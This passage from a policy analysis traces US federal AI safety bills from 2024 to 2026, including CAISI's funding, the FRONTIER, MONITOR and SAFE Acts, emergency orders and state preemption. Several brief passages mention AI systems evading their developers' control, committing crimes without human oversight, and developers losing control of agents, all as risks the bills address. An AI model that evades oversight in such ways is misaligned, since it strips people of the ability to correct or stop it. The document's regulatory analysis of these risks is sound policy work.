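Timing probably explains the failure of these bills better than resistance to regulation does, since none of them would have restricted what an AI company could release. The roadmap came out less than eight months before the end of a Congress, in an election year. Republicans then won the Senate, and in January 2025 Schumer lost his control over which bills reached a vote.

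### Privacy, deepfakes and evaluation before release

The working group supported a comprehensive privacy law that would limit how much personal data companies collect, give consumers rights over that data and regulate the brokers who sell it. Congress has not passed such a law, although this was one of the roadmap's firmer requests.

The working group asked for legislation on both AI-generated images of child sexual abuse and intimate images spread without consent. President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on May 19, 2025. It makes publishing such intimate images a crime, including ones made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. It is the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected bills. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue the people who make or share the images,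 passed the Senate in January 2026 but was still pending in the House in August.

It is hard to say whether the roadmap helped the TAKE IT DOWN Act pass. The Act's Senate sponsor, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, was not in the working group, and people had complained about nonconsensual intimate images long before the roadmap appeared in May 2024. The subject also suited the group's search for consensus, because such images have identifiable victims and almost no defenders. A bill on the unauthorized use of a person's voice or likeness, another subject the roadmap raised, had not advanced past introduction by August 2026.

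No Senate committee appears to have worked out when the law should require evaluation before release, the roadmap's request closest to licensing. Individual senators proposed their own answers in bills, beginning with the December bill.

The House Science Committee came closer to the subject in June 2026, when it approved a group of AI bills, but these were limited to voluntary measures on related questions. One bill would create guidelines for preparing federal data, another a program for reporting flaws in AI systems, and a third resources for documenting models. The votes were unanimous, which suggests that the two parties could agree on measures of this kind. In September, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* (St. George, 2026) reported that Congress was not expected to vote on AI regulation soon.

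The executive branch has written something closer to what the working group asked for. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The working group had wanted committees to settle the question through legislation, which would have produced a public text and a vote.

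### The AI Safety Institute under a new name

The U.S. AI Safety Institute was one of the roadmap's funding priorities. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it inside NIST. The name may still be changing. The House's H.R. 9363 calls it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and in October FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) used the abbreviation CAISSI.

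The center is the AI industry's main contact in the government for testing, research and advice on good practice. Developers sign agreements that let it evaluate their models before release. In May 2026 NIST said the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that had not been released. The government is therefore doing part of what both groups of senators wanted, but the agreements are voluntary and the center cannot block a release.

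The center's budget is small. In a letter asking for more funding, U.S. House members (2026) wrote that Congress had given NIST $55 million for AI work in fiscal year 2026, including $10 million for the center. That $10 million is a fifth of the sum the December bill authorized for its proposed office.

NIST has asked to raise the center's funding from its current $11 million to $28 million in 2027, according to Gates and Szakal (2026) in *NIST Budget Update*. The center would use the increase to lead American testing of commercial AI, including for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and to analyze leading Chinese models. Part of the money would come from the rest of NIST, because the same request would cut its laboratory programs from $844 million to $729 million. In June the House was considering a similar total for the laboratories.

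In the House Science Committee, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, offered and then withdrew two amendments, one to raise the center's authorized funding to $100 million and another to let it hire enough technical experts to do its job. The White House's science director, Michael Kratsios, had told Obernolte in January that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). The think tank IFP suggested ways to fund the center without waiting for a large appropriation, such as moving existing NIST funds or using a Commerce Department reserve for one-time expenses.

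The center has also had problems unrelated to money. In June 2026 Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter in which the senator raised reports that officials had ordered the center to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The center's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, and the head of NIST took over temporarily. By November the center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing research, and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

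Some of the center's work still reaches the public through partners. In October the company Scale AI published DualChem, a test it produced with the center that is meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. The test is one small example of the better measurements that the roadmap recommended funding.

H.R. 9363, which Obernolte introduced with Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, would give the center a legal basis, so that an administration could not simply close it. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 in June 2026. According to Congresswoman Foushee's office (2026), the center's duties under the bill would include measuring risks from frontier AI systems. The committee added a duty to assess trends in AI research that AI systems carry out on their own, which relates to the dangers MIRI had accused the framework of ignoring. Neither the committee's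 summary nor Foushee's mentions any power over the release of AI systems.

### Funding and licensing without a test of either

Congress adopted neither plan, so it is unknown which would have made frontier models safer. Nobody knows what NIST's testers would have learned with a large share of the proposed $32 billion a year, or whether a licensing agency would have stopped a dangerous release. If a model causes a disaster in the next few years, supporters of licensing can argue that the working group should have asked for more, but opponents can fairly answer that Congress did not provide even the money the roadmap requested.

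The outcomes weaken one practical argument for the roadmap, that leaving out contentious ideas would let Congress pass the rest. The working group left out licensing and still got almost none of what it asked for. Licensing might not have fared better, though. Romney did not expect it to pass that year, and a contested bill would have needed the same scarce Senate time as an uncontroversial one on research computing.

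The center's experience is more informative about how a license might have worked in practice. With a similar budget, a licensing agency might have delayed releases for months or approved models after a superficial check. The center's 40 or more evaluations suggest the number of models is manageable but reveal little about how thorough the testing was.

A license would also have given more power to whoever controlled the agency. The White House now supervises the center's staff, and the results of their tests mostly stay private. Under the framework, the same arrangement would have let a president's advisers decide which companies could release their best models, though a supporter of licensing could reply that Congress could have made the agency independent. Under the roadmap's approach, the center can only advise, which limits the danger of political control but also lets a developer release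 a model despite the center's findings.

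## How later bills treat approval before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can test a frontier model before release but cannot block the release. Since 2025, lawmakers in both chambers have proposed giving the government more control. Of the main federal proposals, only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act of December 2026 would clearly make a developer wait for approval, as the April 2024 framework would have done. Most of the others would let the developer release the model unless someone intervened.

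### Hawley and Blumenthal: a test with no pass mark

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed licensing AI companies in 2023, but their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 does not include a license. The bill would create a testing program in the Energy Department, one of the four options the framework gave for its oversight entity. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and give the department the materials it asked for. Releasing a system without meeting these requirements would be illegal, with a fine of at least $1 million a day.

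This resembles a license, but the developer would not need to pass the test it is required to take. A developer could still release a model that gave testers real help with a weapon. The department would report its findings and recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress. The bill therefore requires a government audit, and Hawley and Blumenthal, like Romney's group in December 2024, had moved at least one step down from a license.

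### The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026

The next major proposal came from the House in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would have written CAISI into law, required developers to disclose their safety practices and protected whistleblowers.

The draft would have licensed auditors rather than developers. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish a safety framework, issue a safety report before releasing each new frontier model and report accidents to the center. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* adds that the center would have licensed private "independent verification organizations" to audit these developers.

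The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* compared the verifiers' work to a crash test. The center would have decided how much risk was acceptable, with advice from the White House science office and the national security agencies. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could have gone to court, but nothing in this arrangement would have stopped the release unless a judge acted in time.

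### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

Obernolte and Trahan turned the part of the draft about frontier models into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) and introduced it on July 23 with two more members from each party. The bill had not left committee, according to *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a page on the bill-tracking site LegiScan.

The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, which settles a question Romney's group left open. A developer's duties increase with its size, measured over the previous 36 months.

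| Developer | Revenue and AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | The above, plus registration, a public safety framework and a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | All of the above, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

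A developer must meet both financial tests to move up a tier. A startup that had spent $2 billion but earned only $30 million could train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations without having to register with the government or provide it with a framework or audit. The size test protects new entrants, as Romney's group also wanted to do, but it doesn't measure how dangerous the startup's model is.

None of these duties requires government approval. The developer must publish its report on a model "before, or concurrently with" the release. A large developer may not develop or release a frontier model without a current registration statement on file, but the statement covers only matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the bill gives officials no power to reject one because a model is unsafe.

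The verifier would assess how the company manages risk and report at least every six months. It would not approve each model either, so a company could release one between reports, although the Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time. Unusually, safeguards would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass with a risk that would disqualify a less useful one.

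### Emergency orders

The government's strongest power in the July bill is an emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

These catastrophes are single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They include attacks with weapons that a model helped someone make, serious crimes, such as cyberattacks, that a model commits without human oversight, and harm from a model that evades its developer's control. MIRI had asked Romney's group to cover this last danger, but the December bill did not.

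The Secretary may not have to wait until the last moment to act, because "imminent" is defined loosely. It covers any "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. The Secretary could argue that a model that gives novices real help with a pathogen presents such a risk the day it is finished. A company would answer that Congress must have meant something more by "imminent", and a court might agree. If a court accepted the Secretary's reading, the emergency power would work much like the December bill's power to prohibit.

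The Secretary would normally give the company a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, but not if the danger left no time. The company would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The provisional order would lapse on day 45 unless the Secretary had replaced it with a final order, which would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order as often as necessary but would have to make a new finding each time.

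A company could shorten the first stage by asking for its hearing early. If it asked on day 2 and the Secretary took the full 30 days to decide, the provisional order would lapse on day 39, a week after the decision. The Secretary could not then issue another provisional order against the same activity without materially different facts, and could issue a final order only while a provisional one was in force. As under the December bill, an office that missed its deadline could lose its power over a model it still thought dangerous.

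The emergency power is better than the December bill's in two ways. Officials could use it at any time, whereas the earlier power to prohibit would have expired soon after a 90-day review. It would also cover training and internal use. An order would normally extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not evade the order by copying the model's abilities into a new one.

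But the government would be less likely to see a model before its release. The December bill would have required developers to send test results for each model before release, while the FRONTIER Act relies on periodic reports, verifiers and incident reports. If an order came the day after an open-weight model's release, it would bind the developer and anyone knowingly working with it, but it could not recall copies already downloaded.

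Violating an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day, ten times the December bill's maximum fine. A willful violator could also go to prison for up to 10 years, the same term the December bill set for releasing a prohibited model.

### A stricter baseline and a threshold that only rises

The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, improves on the December bill's baseline, which would have made new models look less dangerous as smaller chatbots improved. It excuses a model for giving out information only if something similar is publicly available from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer could not defend its model by pointing to a small chatbot that gives the same answer.

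The bill handles the compute threshold less well. The under secretary of commerce who would run the system could raise it by regulation, but lowering it would require another act of Congress. Training methods are becoming more efficient, so more capable models would fall below the threshold each year. Under the December bill, only Congress could have changed the threshold, but the Secretary would have had to recommend changes in either direction.

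### The Senate negotiators' draft

In September 2026 the Senate seemed close to a bill of its own. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators might introduce it within a week. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters account of its terms, based on information from Senate aides and others involved in or familiar with the talks.

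Developers of the most capable models would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power to give the government or who would run the tests. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models.

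In these respects, the draft is closest to the December bill. Under both, the government would have to act to stop a release, and developers would not need a permit. The draft would add review by a judge, which the December bill did not expressly provide.

In November 2023, Klobuchar and John Thune, now the majority leader, introduced a bill that would have let developers certify their own compliance with federal standards. Nearly three years later, they were negotiating over a power to block a release. The third negotiator, Ted Cruz, chairs the Commerce Committee, where the December bill died. These three senators, at least, had moved toward stronger control since the roadmap.

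On October 9, Hashim and Irwin (2026) wrote in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that a deal on the Thune–Klobuchar bill appeared to be a long way off. Some Democrats also feared that Republicans would try to pass a bill of their choosing between the election and the new Congress.

### The MONITOR Act

Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judge in *The strongest AI bills yet*, from the newsletter Transformer, that the bill would set up a full licensing system for advanced models. Developers would need approval before releasing a model.

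Of the later bills, this one comes closest to the April 2024 framework. The main differences are that Schiff's bill creates a new regulator in the Commerce Department and assigns testing to independent verification organizations. Romney's group had left open who would regulate and who would test.

Private verifiers could speed up review, but they could also create a second queue, because a developer would need a qualified organization willing to test its model as well as an official ready to approve it. The July version of the FRONTIER Act allowed for a shortage of verifiers by giving the largest developers a year to hire one, starting when the department had licensed the first verifier with room for a client. Under a licensing system, a shortage could delay releases unless the law provided for temporary permission.

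Schiff's reasons also go beyond those of Romney's group, whose framework dealt only with people who misuse AI. In his September essay *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote about developers losing control of AI agents and called for independent monitors inside AI companies.

### The SAFE AI Act draft

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on November 19 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The text followed on December 2 as a discussion draft.

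Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

This amounts to a license if a developer must wait for the evaluators' results before release. Otherwise, the Secretary has only a power to prohibit, though with much better information than the December bill would have provided.

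Hashim and colleagues rate SAFE as stronger than MONITOR, even though only MONITOR has a clear license. Their main reason is that SAFE would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of their development. In effect, CAISI could forbid AI research that runs without people. The framework left this gap, since a company could obey a release license while using an unreleased model to build its successor.

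The draft's weakness is its timetable. The Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt work, but most of the other measures would not take effect until 18 months after enactment.

### Other proposals in Congress

Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that dozens of AI bills were before Congress by September 2026. Some addressed dangerous models in ways other than approval before release. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to be able to shut their systems down, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. This requirement would help after a release but would not delay it.

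Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The ban goes further than licensing because no developer could get approval to build superintelligence.

The outline *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) borrows from the rules for nuclear sites and laboratories that handle pathogens. Federal agencies would define levels of hazard and the safeguards each level requires, and independent examiners inside the companies would check them. The levels resemble the tiers in the 2024 Senate framework, which limited who could use a model, but a higher level would instead require stronger safeguards.

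Anthropic also wrote a bill. In June it had called for a system that would let the government block a model that failed its tests, but critics thought the draft it circulated to lawmakers in the fall did not go nearly that far. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is under existing law. After the backlash, the company said it would revise the bill, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

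### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Covered | Check | Government's power | If the government does nothing | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal, 2025 | Systems above 10^26 operations | Energy Department testing | Can bar release by a developer that does not take part | Release is lawful for a developer that has complied | Not addressed |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Developers above $50 million in revenue, with more duties above $500 million | Safety report; audits by licensed verifiers | Attorneys general can go to court | Release is lawful | Overridden in part for three years |
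| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Models above 10^26 operations; duties rise with size | Safety report; audits and verifiers for bigger companies | Emergency orders | Release is lawful | Overridden on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | The most capable models | Undecided | Can block unsafe models | Release is lawful | Overridden |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Frontier models | Independent verifiers | Can block dangerous models | Release is lawful | Stronger laws survive |
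| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Advanced models | Independent verifiers | Grants or refuses approval | Release is unlawful | Stronger laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act draft, December 2026 | Frontier models, including internal use | Government evaluators and standards | Can block release and limit development | Depends on whether testing must finish first | Stronger laws survive |

On the scale from disclosure to licensing, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the June draft belong with audits, though each carries a stronger sanction. Both versions of the FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft belong with the power to prohibit. MONITOR would create a license, and SAFE is at the same level or just below.

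Trahan's revised bill is the least demanding of the three December texts because it would set no binding federal safety standards. The bill also lost its bipartisan sponsorship in the revision, at least for now. Obernolte had not formally joined the new version, though Trahan was still talking to him.

### State laws and preemption

California, New York and Illinois have passed their own frontier AI laws, which apply while Congress debates. These laws deal mainly with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so they are closer to disclosure rules than to licensing. They can also cover companies that a federal bill would exempt. The June draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, while the state laws use revenue only to identify large developers, according to Future of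 Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Ziosi and colleagues expected how California implements its law to influence AI policy well beyond the state.

For most of 2026, the leading federal proposals would have preempted some of these laws, meaning that federal law would replace them. Preemption matters to licensing because a weak federal law can block a strong state one. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors aimed its preemption clause at the three states' laws, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists by name. The clause also covers any state requirement that a developer get outside approval before releasing a model, if the purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk. The act would therefore have stopped California from requiring a license without requiring one itself.

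The July clause was still narrower than some earlier ideas. In 2025 lawmakers considered a ten-year ban on state AI rules, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called "too blunt", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft would have overridden state laws for three years.

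Critics on both sides thought three years of preemption was too long. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the June draft was the best federal plan for frontier safety so far, but in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) he judged it "net-negative as written" because it would preempt so many state laws. That judgment is fair if states are likely to go beyond disclosure and Congress is slow to update its own rules. It is weaker if states would have stopped at disclosure anyway, since the draft would add outside verification.

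By December, all three leading texts left stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues called a remarkable shift. This removes one objection to a modest federal law, because states could add to it, but it also removes something the industry and the White House had wanted in return for accepting federal rules.

### The White House

President Trump's clearest request to Congress has been to preempt state AI laws that conflict with his administration's policy. In December 2025 he ordered the White House science office to recommend a federal law that would do so, and a draft framework followed in March 2026, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. None of the three December texts meets that request.

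The administration's attitude to safety rules has changed more. Bullock traced the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unusual hacking ability. Officials who had dismissed the dangers began to take them seriously. By December the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a White House group led by the director of national intelligence, had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

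Transformer described MONITOR as formalizing the administration's current approach. If so, developers already wait for the government's approval in practice, though the June 2026 executive order set up voluntary testing and disclaimed mandatory licensing. Such an informal system has the main drawback of a license, which is delay, but lacks deadlines, published criteria and appeals. A statute could supply these and so protect companies as well as the public.

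The July FRONTIER Act would also have limited the White House by making the bill's emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Companies could have challenged in court any other restriction imposed for that reason. A president who wants broad discretion might object to this limit more than to the safety rules.

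### The senators of 2024 and the next Congress

None of the nine senators behind the 2024 texts is leading any of these proposals. Romney is out of office. Nathaniel Moran, who sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act with Ted Lieu, is a House Republican from Texas, not Senator Jerry Moran of Kansas. In April 2026, Young, Heinrich and Rounds returned to one of the roadmap's uncontroversial requests, the bill on shared computing for researchers. This fits the roadmap's emphasis on funding, but it is weak evidence of their current views on licensing, since a senator can support both the bill and licensing.

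The other senators' ideas have lasted better than their leadership on the issue. In December 2024, Romney's group chose the Commerce Department to house the regulator, and all three leading texts two years later would also put it there. The working group asked committees to decide when to require evaluation before release, and lawmakers, mostly ones who did not write the roadmap, have since offered several answers.

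Every bill still pending will lapse on January 3, 2027, a month after Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. Committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats will control both chambers from January, so the sponsors of MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act can reintroduce them under friendlier leaders. The bills will still need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. So far, only SAFE has a Republican sponsor.
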